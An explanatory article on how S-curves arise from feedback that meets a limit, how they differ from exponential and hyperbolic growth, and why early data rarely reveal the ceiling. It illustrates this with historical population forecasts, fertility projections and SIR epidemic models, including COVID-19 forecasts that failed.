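# S-curve growth: feedback that meets a limit, and how it differs from exponential growth

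## Feedback, limits and the shapes of growth

An S-curve, or sigmoid, rises faster and faster, then more and more slowly as it flattens out near an upper limit, called its ceiling. Its inflection point is the moment when it rises fastest. Populations, epidemics, rumours and sales of new products often follow S-curves. In these cases, what has already grown causes more growth until something runs short, such as food or people who have not yet caught the disease.

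The early part of an S-curve looks almost the same as exponential growth, which has no ceiling. Anyone who has to act on a trend before it is complete therefore has data that fit several possible futures. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with four curves whose ceilings are 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. Each grows exponentially, at the same rate, until it reaches half of its own ceiling, so the four coincide below a level of 0.25. Even perfect measurements up to that level would not show whether the curve would level off at twice that level or twenty times it. The same uncertainty applies to current trends in artificial intelligence (AI), where computing power and several measures of ability have been growing fast for years.

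### Three growth laws

In a positive feedback loop, the more there is of something, the more is added to it. "Positive" here means self-reinforcing, so the term applies to a spreading virus as well as a savings account. *Exploring S-Shaped Growth* (Martin, 1996), a teaching paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses the example of a couple who bring two rabbits to a farm in Provence. The rabbits' young grow up and breed too, so more rabbits produce more young.

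The simplest assumption about such a loop is that every unit contributes equally, however many units there are. This gives exponential growth:

dy/dt = ry

Here y is the level, t is time and dy/dt is the amount added per unit of time. The constant r is the growth rate, the proportional increase per unit of time. The solution is y = y₀ exp(rt), where y₀ is the level at the start and exp is the exponential function. The doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r, which does not depend on the level. A population that grows at 2% a year takes about 35 years to double, whether it numbers a thousand or a billion.

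In some processes the loop itself becomes stronger as the level rises. The growth rate is then no longer constant, and the result is hyperbolic growth:

dy/dt = ky^(1+ε), with ε above zero

The growth rate, ky^ε, increases with y, so doubling times shrink. With ε = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into twice the time of the first, and y reaches infinity at a finite date, t = 1/(ky₀). For other positive values of ε, the date is 1/(εky₀^ε). Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*, point out that any positive ε, however small, produces such a date. Since no real quantity becomes infinite, they treat the date as a sign that the process is heading for a change of regime.

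Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses arithmetic to show how a feedback loop can strengthen itself. An imaginary economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises from 1 to 4. With four times as much to invest, the economy adds four units of each in the next generation instead of one, raising each from 2 to 6. Tripling all four multiplies output by nine, to 36, compared with a fourfold rise the generation before. If technology stood still in this example, output would only double each generation, which is exponential growth.

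The third law adds a limit. On Martin's farm the supply of water is fixed, so each rabbit's share shrinks as the numbers rise, and more rabbits die. This is a negative feedback loop, in which a larger population leads to larger losses. Martin stresses that the loop is present from the beginning but is too weak at first to matter.

Martin's general model shows how the two loops combine. Births run at three times the normal death rate. The death rate climbs in a straight line with crowding, and reaches three times its normal value when the population reaches some number K. Births minus deaths, per animal, therefore fall in a straight line from an initial value r to zero at K. That is the logistic equation, first published by the mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst:

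dy/dt = ry(1 − y/K)

If births ran at five times the normal death rate and crowding had the same effect, the population would stop growing at twice the earlier number. So the ceiling depends on the strength of both loops as well as the amount of water.

The solution of the logistic equation is

y(t) = K / (1 + A exp(−rt)), where A = (K − y₀)/y₀

K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate the quantity would have without a limit. A is the room left at the start divided by the starting level, so it is large when the quantity starts far below the ceiling. As time passes, exp(−rt) shrinks towards zero and y approaches K. The inflection point comes at exactly half the ceiling, at time (ln A)/r.

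Logistic, exponential and hyperbolic growth are closely related. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) changes the minus sign in the logistic equation to a plus and calls the result the "anti-Verhulst equation". Both equations give nearly exponential growth while the level is low. The logistic curve later levels off, while the anti-Verhulst curve becomes hyperbolic and runs to infinity.

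### A worked example

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every period. The table shows its growth under the three laws, with two different ceilings for the logistic curve. The hyperbolic column has the same initial growth rate and an ε of only 0.1.

| Periods | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | Exponential | Hyperbolic, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 32 | 70 |
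| 8 | 204 | 250 | 256 | about 3,250 |
| 10 | 506 | 929 | 1,024 | about 135,000 |
| 12 | 804 | 2,906 | 4,096 | about 55 million |

After five periods, the logistic curve with the lower ceiling is 3% below the exponential one, a gap that a small counting error would hide. The gap grows to 20% after eight periods and 50% after ten. It is almost exactly the share of the ceiling that the quantity has already reached: 3% at a level of 31 out of 1,000, and 20% at 204 out of 1,000. A limit therefore has hardly any visible effect on the data while the quantity is still far below it.

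Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the end of rapid growth only a little. The curve with a ceiling of 1,000 reaches its inflection point after 10.0 periods, and the curve with a ceiling of 10,000 after 13.3. The difference is the number of doublings in a factor of ten, about 3.3. If each doubling takes a year, a forecaster who underestimates the ceiling by a factor of ten will predict the inflection about three years and four months too early. But an error of only one doubling time in the date means the ceiling is off by a factor of two.

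The hyperbolic curve separates from the others much sooner and reaches infinity after 14.4 periods. Its first doubling is only about 3% faster than an exponential one, and each later doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before.

### The growth rate as a test

The growth rate of a logistic curve, r(1 − y/K), falls from the very start, so the common description of an S-curve as exponential growth that eventually stops is misleading in this case. The rate is down by a tenth when the level reaches a tenth of the ceiling, and by half at the inflection point. The amount added each period keeps rising until then, so someone who looked only at additions could miss the slowdown. In the example with a ceiling of 1,000, the quantity grows by 80% in the eighth period, 66% in the ninth and 49% in the tenth, while the amounts added are 90, 135 and 167.

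Some limits take effect late. The four curves that Sandberg and colleagues drew show no slowdown below half the ceiling. In Martin's rabbit simulation, water is plentiful for months and the death rate stays constant. The death rate begins to rise around month 8, the inflection comes around month 10, and by month 15 the population is close to its ceiling of 500. Gradual slowing is an early sign of a logistic limit, but a limit that takes effect late may not show in the growth rate until shortly before the inflection.

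The natural way to tell the three laws apart is to plot the growth rate against the level, as Nielsen (2015) explains in *Mathematics of Predicting Growth*. The growth rate between two observations is the increase divided by the earlier level and by the elapsed time. The plot is flat for exponential growth, a straight line sloping down for logistic growth, and a straight line sloping up from zero for hyperbolic growth with ε = 1. Other values of ε give a rising curve.

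Extending the downward line to a growth rate of zero gives an estimate of the ceiling, which is the level at that point. Nielsen warns against treating this estimate as the real capacity of the environment unless independent evidence ties it to a known limit. It is the level at which growth would stop if the present pattern continued, and a process that is exhausting its resources may collapse before it gets there.

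Real growth rates are noisy, and Nielsen recommends smoothing the data before calculating them. The size of the growing quantity is much less sensitive to these fluctuations. In historical data for Sweden, births minus deaths swung widely as a share of the population, yet a curve with a constant growth rate fits the size of the population reasonably well until near the end of the series. Long-run curves are therefore easy to fit, but a chart of size can look smooth for some time after the growth rate has begun to change.

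A falling growth rate is not proof of a ceiling either. *Understanding patient-derived tumor organoid growth through an integrated imaging and mathematical modeling framework* (Gunnarsson, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compares several growth laws on organoids, small clumps of tumour cells grown in the laboratory. One law describes a ball in which only the cells at the surface divide, so that dy/dt = ay^(2/3). As the ball gets bigger, the surface makes up a smaller share of it and the growth rate declines. But the rate never reaches zero, the amounts added keep rising, and the ball grows without limit. To support a claim that growth is approaching a ceiling, the plotted growth rate has to head towards zero at some finite level.

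A log scale shows the same differences in an ordinary chart over time. Equal distances on the scale stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000, and the slope of the line is the growth rate. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, hyperbolic growth bends upwards until it is nearly vertical, and logistic growth starts out almost straight and then flattens. The S shape disappears, and the inflection point is no longer visible. A logistic curve that rises from 1 towards a limit of 1,000 goes through about ten doublings, nine of them before the inflection point, which therefore sits close to the top of the chart.

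For hyperbolic growth, Nielsen suggests another plot, of 1/y against time. When ε = 1, this plot is a straight line that falls to zero at the date when the formula becomes infinite. If the quantity starts to leave the hyperbolic path, the plot bends away from that line, which makes the change easy to see.

### Other S-curves

The logistic curve is the standard S-curve, but many others exist. Sandberg and colleagues write a family of them as dy/dt = r × H(y) × y, where H is a damping term that begins at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling, K. In the logistic case H is 1 − y/K. In practice damping may not follow a straight line, and a different H can change when the inflection occurs and how high it is relative to the ceiling.

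In the Gompertz curve, the growth rate is proportional to ln(K/y), the logarithm of the ratio of the ceiling to the current level. The growth rate decays exponentially over time, losing the same fraction of its value in every period. Damping is therefore strong early on, and the approach to the ceiling is long and slow. According to *Biological and statistical interpretation of size-at-age, mixed-effects models of growth*, the inflection comes at 37% of the final size, against 50% for the logistic curve. Benjamin Gompertz devised the formula to describe human mortality, and biologists later adopted it because it happened to fit the growth of many species. Gunnarsson and colleagues found that it described their colon cancer organoids well.

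Knowing the ceiling and the initial growth rate is not enough to date the slowdown, because the timing also depends on whether growth follows a logistic or a Gompertz curve. A Gompertz curve that starts at 1, with the same initial growth rate as in the worked example and the same ceiling of 1,000, reaches 79 after ten periods, while the logistic curve reaches 506. The Gompertz curve's inflection comes after about 19 periods instead of 10.

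The Bass curve comes from marketing. Frank Bass introduced it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on eleven consumer goods. People who do not yet own the product buy it for two reasons: some respond to outside influences such as advertising, and others imitate earlier buyers. As *The Bass Model*, a technical note on the method, puts it in symbols, the chance that a remaining customer buys at a given moment is p + (q/M)N. N is the number of buyers so far, M is the number who will ever buy, p measures outside influence and q measures imitation. Multiplying by the customers who remain gives

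dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

Damping comes from the shrinking pool of people who have not yet bought. If p is zero, the equation is the logistic one. If p is above zero, sales can begin with no earlier buyers, which is impossible in the logistic model. Sales then also peak before half the market has bought, as long as imitation is the stronger influence.

### Overshoot

All of these curves rise to the ceiling and stay there, because growth in them responds at once to the current level. But many real limits act with a delay. For example, a herd can go on breeding for a season after the pasture has begun to fail. *Delay, Overshoot And Oscillation*, a University of Leeds teaching page based on J. D. Sterman's textbook *Business Dynamics* (2000), explains that with a delay, the level passes the ceiling before the limiting loop takes effect, and then swings above and below it if the ceiling stays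 fixed.

In the worked example, a delay weakens the limit's effect on early growth and makes the later fall much worse. The ceiling is again 1,000, but growth in each period now depends on crowding two periods before that period began. After eight periods the quantity is about 245, closer to the exponential figure of 256 than to the logistic figure of 204. It passes 1,000 in the eleventh period, peaks at about 2,300 in the thirteenth, and is below 200 four periods later.

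Overshoot may also lower the ceiling. The University of Leeds' *Delay, Overshoot And Collapse* gives the example of animals that destroy their grassland by overgrazing and then starve. Breierova (1997), in *Generic Structures*, another of the MIT teaching papers, begins with the town of Goldfield, Arizona. Miners struck gold there in 1892, and for five years about 4,000 people lived in the district. Mining made the town grow but also used up the gold, and when the vein ran out, the miners left. Roodman got the same pattern by adding natural resources to a model of the world economy. Output in the simulation rose explosively, exhausted the resources and then fell.

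How such a collapse ends depends on whether the resource can recover. Breierova also simulated a herd of deer that feeds on slow-growing vegetation. The herd grows exponentially for years, peaks around year 12 and then crashes, because the remaining deer still eat the vegetation faster than it grows back. Once most of the deer have died, the vegetation returns, and if a few deer survive, the herd can grow and collapse again.

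## Human population: ceilings that moved and an explosion that did not come

The logistic curve began as a theory of human population growth. The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that an unchecked population grows exponentially until food shortages stop it. In 1838 the Belgian mathematician Verhulst expressed this limit as a formula in which the growth rate falls as the population approaches a ceiling. He introduced the name "logistic" in a longer paper of 1845, *Recherches mathématiques sur la loi d'accroissement de la population*. In that paper's version, growth is exponential at first and becomes logistic only after a certain time.

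### Verhulst's ceilings for Belgium

Three population figures at equal intervals are enough to determine a logistic curve. Belgium had about 3.63 million people in 1815, 4.25 million in 1830 and 4.80 million in 1845. From these figures Verhulst calculated that the population would grow by 2.6% a year without a limit, and that its ceiling was 6.6 million. He was wary of this prediction, according to the Nautilus magazine article *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?*. The calculation is very sensitive to small errors. An 1845 figure 1% higher would have raised the ceiling to about 7.8 million.

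In 1847 Verhulst instead assumed that the number of people added each year, not the growth rate, falls linearly as the population rises. The same three figures then gave a ceiling of 9.4 million. Belgium passed the first ceiling around 1900 and the second in the 1960s, and it now has close to 12 million inhabitants. France also outgrew its ceiling, which PlanetCalc's *The Verhulst model* puts at 38.6 million using the French data that Verhulst had. The French population was 67.4 million in 2020.

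### Pearl and Reed's ceiling for the United States

Verhulst's work had little influence until the 1920s. According to a COMAP teaching module, the statistician Udny Yule thought in 1925 that this was probably because Verhulst was far ahead of his time. By then, Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University had made the curve famous by applying it to the population of the United States.

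Pearl and Reed did their calculations in 1919, using the thirteen census counts from 1790 to 1910. Their curve passes exactly through the counts of 1790, 1850 and 1910 and close to the others. With y in millions and x in years since 1780, it is

y = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32 exp(−0.0313x))

The ceiling is therefore about 197 million, and the inflection point falls in 1914, four years after the last count. The only sign of a limit was a fall in the growth rate, from 35% in the 1790s to 21% in the first decade of the twentieth century.

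The forecast stayed close to the census counts for twenty years. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, compared it with three new counts and found it 1.6% too high in 1920, 0.25% too low in 1930 and 3.7% too high in 1940. They could not tell whether the 1940 error was a passing fluctuation or the start of a different trend. As a precaution, they fitted a second curve to all the counts up to 1940, which lowered the ceiling to 184 million. They hoped to be able to say in 1950 which curve was better.

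The table sets both curves against the census. The later counts come from Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*.

| Year | First curve (millions) | Second curve (millions) | Census (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 106.1 | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 120.1 | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 132.8 | 131.4 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |

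By 1970 the US population had passed both ceilings. The second curve was fitted to more data but was less accurate from 1950 onwards, because the low growth of the 1930s had lowered its ceiling. Births had fallen during the Depression, and Congress had cut immigration sharply in 1924. After the Second World War, births rose in a baby boom that lasted into the 1960s, and a 1965 law reopened the country to large-scale immigration. Americans also lived longer. Food did not limit the population, as farmers more than quadrupled the maize they harvested per acre between 1940 and 2000.

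The population grew by 7% in the 1930s, 15% in the 1940s and more than 18% in the 1950s. A logistic curve cannot fit this rise, whatever its ceiling, because its percentage growth rate always falls.

Pearl and colleagues had allowed for such a failure. They had always said that a population would stay on its curve unless there was a serious change in the climatic, biological, economic or social conditions of its growth, in which case they would calculate a new curve. This caution is reasonable, but it makes the forecast depend on whether conditions will change, which the curve cannot be used to predict. Conditions had already changed a great deal during the years that the curve fitted so well. The territory of the United States more than tripled between 1790 and the 1850s, so 197 million could hardly have been the capacity of a fixed piece of land.

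In these cases, K therefore moved when births, migration or farming changed. A logistic curve that Texas A&M University fitted to all the counts up to 2000 has a ceiling of 442.5 million, more than twice Pearl and Reed's. That figure may be too high. The Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Demographic Headwinds* (2026) cites a Congressional Budget Office projection that the American population will stop growing in 2056. At recent growth rates, the population would still be far below 442 million by then.

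### Infinity on 13 November 2026

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois made the opposite mistake in a *Science* article titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". According to their formula, the number of people on Earth would become infinite on that date.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" began with an objection to the logistic curve. In its account, the curve worked for fruit flies in milk bottles because flies compete for a limited supply and cannot organise, but people communicate and cooperate. A larger human population might therefore be better at protecting itself from natural hazards and improving its living conditions, so it would grow faster the larger it became. More people would produce more technology, which would make room for still more people.

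To turn this into mathematics, they made the growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population and k is a number to be found from the data. They collected 24 independent estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the best fit. It gave k = 0.99, which means that the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population itself. The result is hyperbolic growth:

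N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year, and 0.87 of the way through 2026 is 13 November. The typical error was about 7%, which is small for a formula that covered two thousand years with three fitted constants. The date had an estimated uncertainty of five and a half years either way. The authors added that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

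TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe the population would actually become infinite. His paper was meant to be provocative, and its practical proposal was a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for holding the population steady. But he and his coauthors were serious about the feedback. They wrote that technology had kept up with population for more than 100 generations, and they were confident that it would do so for at least three more.

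For decades the world's population kept up with the formula. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the article and its doomsday, according to Willms's abstract for a mathematics talk, *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* It then quickly fell behind. The actual figures below are from *Rapid Growth of the World Population and Its Socioeconomic Results*, except the last, which is from GlobeChart's *World Population & Demographics*.

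| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 1900 | 1.49 | 1.65 |
| 1950 | 2.45 | 2.52 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.8 |
| January 2026 | about 205 | 8.3 |

The growth rate had fallen below the formula's much earlier. When Umpleby wrote in 1987, the formula implied growth of 2.5% a year, but actual growth was about 1.8% and had been falling since its peak of just over 2% in the 1960s. The population was still above the formula's prediction only because it had grown faster than predicted in the preceding decades.

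The fitted date was also less certain than the stated uncertainty suggests. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers change the constants, notes that a doomsday around 2100 with k = 1.17 also fits the data reasonably well.

### Births fell before food ran out

Malthus expected hunger to stop population growth. Hunger does this by raising the death rate, as it did among Martin's rabbits, but nothing like that happened to humanity as a whole. Life expectancy reached 73.3 years in 2024, 8.4 years more than in 1995, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. Growth slowed because women had fewer children. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026) reports that the fertility rate, the average number of births per woman, fell from about 5 in 1950 to a little above 2 now.

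Demographers call this change the demographic transition. It starts when death rates fall, especially among infants and children, while families remain large. Births then far outnumber deaths, and population growth speeds up. Later, families become smaller, births fall towards the level of deaths, and the population levels off or begins to shrink. The United Nations describes the transition as a universal feature of modern social and economic development, which countries reach at different times.

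The transition also offers another explanation for the acceleration that von Foerster and his colleagues found. *Footprints to singularity* (2021) presents a model in which the growth rate rises because the death rate keeps falling. A hyperbola fits the same history, but the paper rejects it because it "lacks a physical rationale". The two explanations lead to different forecasts. The acceleration has no obvious end if a larger population makes itself grow faster, but it must stop if the cause is falling deaths, because the death rate cannot go below zero and so the growth rate cannot exceed the birth rate.

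The 1960 paper was right that technology would keep pace with population, and the world now feeds more than twice as many people as it did then. But the paper also assumed that better living conditions would lead to faster growth. Instead, as countries became richer, healthier and better educated, couples chose to have fewer children, which broke the feedback loop. The paper had proposed cutting births to about half their level at the time, or slightly more than two children per family. It described this as extraordinarily difficult and mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on large families as possible means.

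Most countries reached low fertility without coercion. Even in China, where the state limited most couples to one child from 1979 to 2015, coercion does not explain the whole decline. China's fertility stayed somewhat above 1.5 births per woman for years under the policy and fell steeply after it ended.

No one could have detected this constraint in 1960 from the population figures alone. Someone who knew about births could have suspected it, because demographers had described the transition in Europe by the 1940s. Knowing how families had changed in a few countries was a better guide to the world's future population than a curve fitted to two thousand years of totals.

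### Birth rates that kept falling

A falling birth rate has to level off because it cannot go below zero. The United Nations has published world population projections since 1951 and has often expected birth rates to level off sooner than they did.

*Whiff After Whiff*, a 2024 post on the blog Do the Math, compares the projections of 2010, 2012, 2015, 2017, 2019 and 2022 with what happened in individual countries. South Korea's fertility rate was 1.22 in 2010, already far below the roughly 2.1 at which a population replaces itself. The early projections showed it rising from about there, but by 2019 it had fallen to 0.91. The 2019 projection allowed for a little further decline before a recovery, and the rate fell below that path too. In Finland, which keeps good records, the rate fell from 1.86 to 1.36 over the same nine years while successive projections showed a recovery. India's rate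 declined smoothly from 2.60 to 2.11, but the projections still bent upwards from the trend.

The blog's sample is biased towards failures, because it deliberately includes the countries where fertility had fallen most. The United Nations' own comparison is more mixed. For example, fertility fell faster than the UN had expected in China, Nigeria and Kenya, but more slowly in Pakistan, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. South Korea's statistics office also overestimated fertility. It had projected a rate of 1.37 for 2022, with 1.00 as its low scenario, according to Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Low Birthrate and Aging Speed, Overwhelming Among OECD Countries*. The actual rate was 0.78.

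Projections of the total number of people have been far more accurate. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) found that most of those made since 1968 were within 1% or 2% of the latest estimates, and none was off by more than 5%. Some of this accuracy came from errors that cancelled out, as in Europe, where the United Nations expected too many children and too few old people. Age structure also makes the total easier to predict. Most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born, and a young population keeps growing for decades after couples start having only two children. The United Nations attributes 79% of the growth it expects by 2054 to this momentum. A wrong birth rate therefore has little effect on a forecast for the next decade or two, but the error accumulates over longer periods.

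Long-range projections have changed considerably as a result. In 2013 the United Nations estimated a chance of about 30% that the world's population would stop growing this century. In 2019 it still expected growth to continue past 2100, when the total would be 10.9 billion. In 2022 it projected a peak of 10.4 billion in the mid-2080s. In 2024 it projected a peak of 10.3 billion at about the same time, with an 80% chance of a peak before 2100. The UN Population Division still presented the 2024 edition as its latest in October 2026.

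That edition again assumes a slight rebound in many countries where women have fewer than two children. The argument for this is that the annual fertility rate falls when women postpone having children, even if they end up with as many as their mothers had, and recovers once the postponement stops. But a temporary dip becomes a less plausible explanation the longer the decline lasts, and couples have no reason to aim for 2.1 children just because that number keeps a population constant. South Korea's fertility rate may at last have reached its turning point in 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, while rates in Colombia and Chile were still falling. Our World in Data's *South Korea's population is set to shrink* reports that, even assuming a rebound from about 0.7 births per woman, the United Nations projects that the country's population will shrink from 52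 million to 22 million by 2100.

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the world's population to peak in 2056, about three decades earlier than the United Nations does. Aris (2026) describes their August 2026 paper in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. According to the Chinese news report *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (红星新闻, 2026), they put the peak at 9 billion and found fertility still trending downwards in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of lasting stabilisation in any. They estimate that world fertility may have fallen below the replacement level in 2026, while the United Nations does not expect it to fall to 2.1 births per woman until the late 2040s.

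## Epidemics: why early data do not show where growth will stop

Pearl and Reed could not know in 1919 what would limit the American population. For an infectious disease, one limit is known in advance, because each infection leaves one fewer person to infect. The total number of cases is still very hard to forecast, because this limit hardly affects case counts until a large part of the population has caught the disease. People also change their behaviour during an epidemic, which may slow the spread long before the disease runs out of people to infect.

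### The susceptible-infected-recovered model

The standard model of an epidemic divides a population into three groups. Susceptible people (S) can still catch the disease, infected people (I) can pass it on, and recovered people (R) are immune. William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published a more general version in 1927. Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model*, write the simple version as follows, with each letter standing for a share of the population:

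dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The term βSI is the flow of new infections. It depends on both S and I because an infection requires contact between a susceptible person and an infected one. The constant β measures how easily the disease spreads, and γ is the rate at which infected people recover, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, R0, the number of people an average case infects when everyone else is susceptible.

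At first S is close to 1, and the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate β − γ. As S falls, more of an infected person's contacts are immune or infected, and the average case infects only R0 × S others. If R0 is 2.5, then when 60% of the population have caught the disease, 40% are still susceptible. Each case then infects 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 other person, and the number of infected people stops rising. The 60% threshold, or 1 − 1/R0 in general, is called the herd immunity level.

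The epidemic does not end there, because about 23% of the population are infected at that moment and go on infecting others. To find the final total, divide the second equation by the first, which removes time:

dI/dS = −1 + 1/(R0 × S)

It follows that S + I − (ln S)/R0 keeps the same value throughout the epidemic. At the start S is almost 1 and I almost 0, so the value is 1. At the end no one is infected, which leaves an equation for S∞, the share of people who never catch the disease:

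S∞ = exp(R0(S∞ − 1))

For an R0 of 2.5, the solution is 0.107, so about 89% of the population eventually catch the disease. The 29% who catch it after the peak are the epidemic's overshoot. Nguyen and colleagues proved that the overshoot in this model is at most 29.8% of the population, which occurs when R0 is about 2.15. A more infectious disease infects more people in total, but most of them before the peak.

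The share of the population infected to date is 1 − S. It follows an S-curve, whose inflection point is the day with the most new infections. That day comes before the number of currently infected people peaks, because this number keeps rising as long as new infections outnumber recoveries. The table gives the share infected to date at each stage.

| R0 | Most new infections per day | Most people infected at once | End of the epidemic |
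|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 27% | 33% | 58% |
| 2 | 36% | 50% | 80% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 60% | 89% |
| 4 | 45% | 75% | 98% |

The inflection comes at a little less than half of the final total, so the curve is close to logistic, and its early slowdown is also small. With an R0 of 2.5, the growth rate of total cases has fallen by only about 1% when 1% of the population have caught the disease, and by 13% when 10% have.

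The model assumes that everyone mixes equally with everyone else. Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *The disease-induced herd immunity level for Covid-19 is substantially lower*, dropped this assumption. They divided a population into six age groups and three levels of social activity. Half of people had the normal number of contacts, a quarter had half that number and a quarter had double the normal number. With an R0 of 2.5, the herd immunity level fell from 60% to 43%. Sociable people catch the disease early and pass it on to many others, so their immunity slows the spread more than the average person's does. In the modified model, 72% of the most active people aged 20 to 39 had caught the disease by the time the population reached herd immunity, but only 27% of the least active.

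Britton and colleagues chose the activity levels arbitrarily and present the 43% as an illustration. But the example shows that the ceiling depends on who meets whom, which early case counts do not show. Two epidemics with the same R0 and duration of infection grow equally fast at first, even if contacts are spread evenly across people in one and unevenly in the other.

This structure also changes over time. *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic* (2020) found that in places hit hard by the first wave, transmission fell much more than a model with equal mixing would predict. The estimated effect of uneven contacts was more than twice as strong during the first wave as in the long term. A place could therefore reach herd immunity temporarily and then lose it.

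### COVID-19 forecasts from 2020

Many people fitted logistic curves to COVID-19 cases in the first months of the pandemic. According to Sandberg and colleagues, the method worked well on Chinese outbreaks once the curves were complete. A data scientist's fit to American cases in April 2020 was excellent at first and then failed. Even early papers that allowed for the known problems of curve fitting were too optimistic.

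In *Prediction of Epidemic Trends in COVID-19 with Logistic Model and Machine Learning*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2020) used data up to 16 June 2020, when countries had reported 8.04 million cases. They fitted a logistic curve to estimate the ceiling on total cases, then used Prophet, a forecasting program, to project the path towards it. They estimated that 14.12 million people worldwide would catch the disease and that the outbreak would peak in late October. They expected Brazil to have about 1.7 million cases by the end of the outbreak.

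Countries had reported 14.35 million cases to the World Health Organization (WHO) by 20 July 2020, according to its *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020). This passed the forecast ceiling less than five weeks after the forecast's data ended. Brazil already had 2.07 million cases. Weekly new cases did not peak until January 2022, when they reached 21 million, according to the Inquirer's *COVID-19 global overview*. That week alone had more cases than the forecast had allowed for the whole pandemic. By 28 June 2026 the total was over 779 million, about 55 times the forecast, and WHO's *COVID-19 Global Risk Assessment- Version 10* (2026) adds that many more infections and reinfections went unreported.

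New variants and reinfections, which no one could have predicted from the case counts of June 2020, explain much of the later growth but not the forecast's error within five weeks. One cause of that error was how Wang and colleagues chose their ceilings. Where the fitted curve had already passed its inflection point, as in Brazil, they took its value about 20 days ahead as the final total, although a logistic curve is still rising then. They also acknowledged that they had assumed a single complete logistic curve, and that the forecast would hold only if the spread of the virus did not change unexpectedly.

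Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, examined whether anyone could have made better forecasts before the peak. They added lockdown to the epidemic model. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, so in the long run a share p/(p + q) of them remain exposed. The epidemic shrinks if R0 × p/(p + q) is below 1 and keeps growing exponentially, but more slowly, if it is above 1.

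Growth slows in both cases as the lockdown takes effect. With typical values from a fit to Spanish data, for example, cases double every 1.7 days before the lockdown and about every 31 days long after it. The epidemic would still keep growing until susceptible people became scarce, though someone who saw the curve bend so strongly might conclude that it was nearly over.

The fit to the Spanish data up to 29 March 2020 could not show whether the curve would flatten or continue to grow exponentially, because the 95% range for the coming weeks included both. The probability of a peak under the existing measures was only 26%. The peak came around 18 April, but this does not refute the estimate, because Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended.

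Better data would not have removed the problem. Castro and colleagues generated complete, error-free data from their own model and fitted the model to the growth phase alone. Those growth-phase data were still compatible with many different futures. The end remained uncertain even after the peak. With Spanish data up to 9 May, the estimated date when active cases would fall below 1,000 ranged over about three months.

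### What early data contain

Sandberg and colleagues explain such failures with the general equation for S-curves from the first section, which they write as

y' = kH(y)y

Here y' is dy/dt, k is the initial growth rate (r above), H is again the damping, and L is the ceiling (K above). While y is small, H is close to 1 and the equation is almost exactly y' = ky. Early observations therefore give a good estimate of k.

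The ceiling is the level at which H reaches zero, and the inflection point is where H(y) × y is greatest. Both depend on the damping at levels the quantity has not yet reached. Rearranging the equation gives H(y) = y'/(ky), so the damping at a given level can be calculated only after growth there has been observed.

A forecaster who uses a logistic curve assumes that damping will follow a straight line, and extends that line to zero to calculate the ceiling. If the real damping has another shape, the calculation gives a precise ceiling that has no basis in the data. Sandberg and colleagues call this "spurious certainty".

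Their simplest counterexample has no damping at all up to half the ceiling:

H(y) = 1 while y is below L/2, and 2 − 2y/L above it

This formula produced the four coinciding curves in the first section. In statistical terms, their ceilings are not identifiable from the early data.

Data up to the inflection point may not show where growth will stop either. In another set of curves, damping follows the logistic line until the level reaches 0.5 and then falls at one of four speeds. The four curves are identical up to their shared inflection point, but their ceilings range from 0.67 with the fastest fall to 1 with the slowest.

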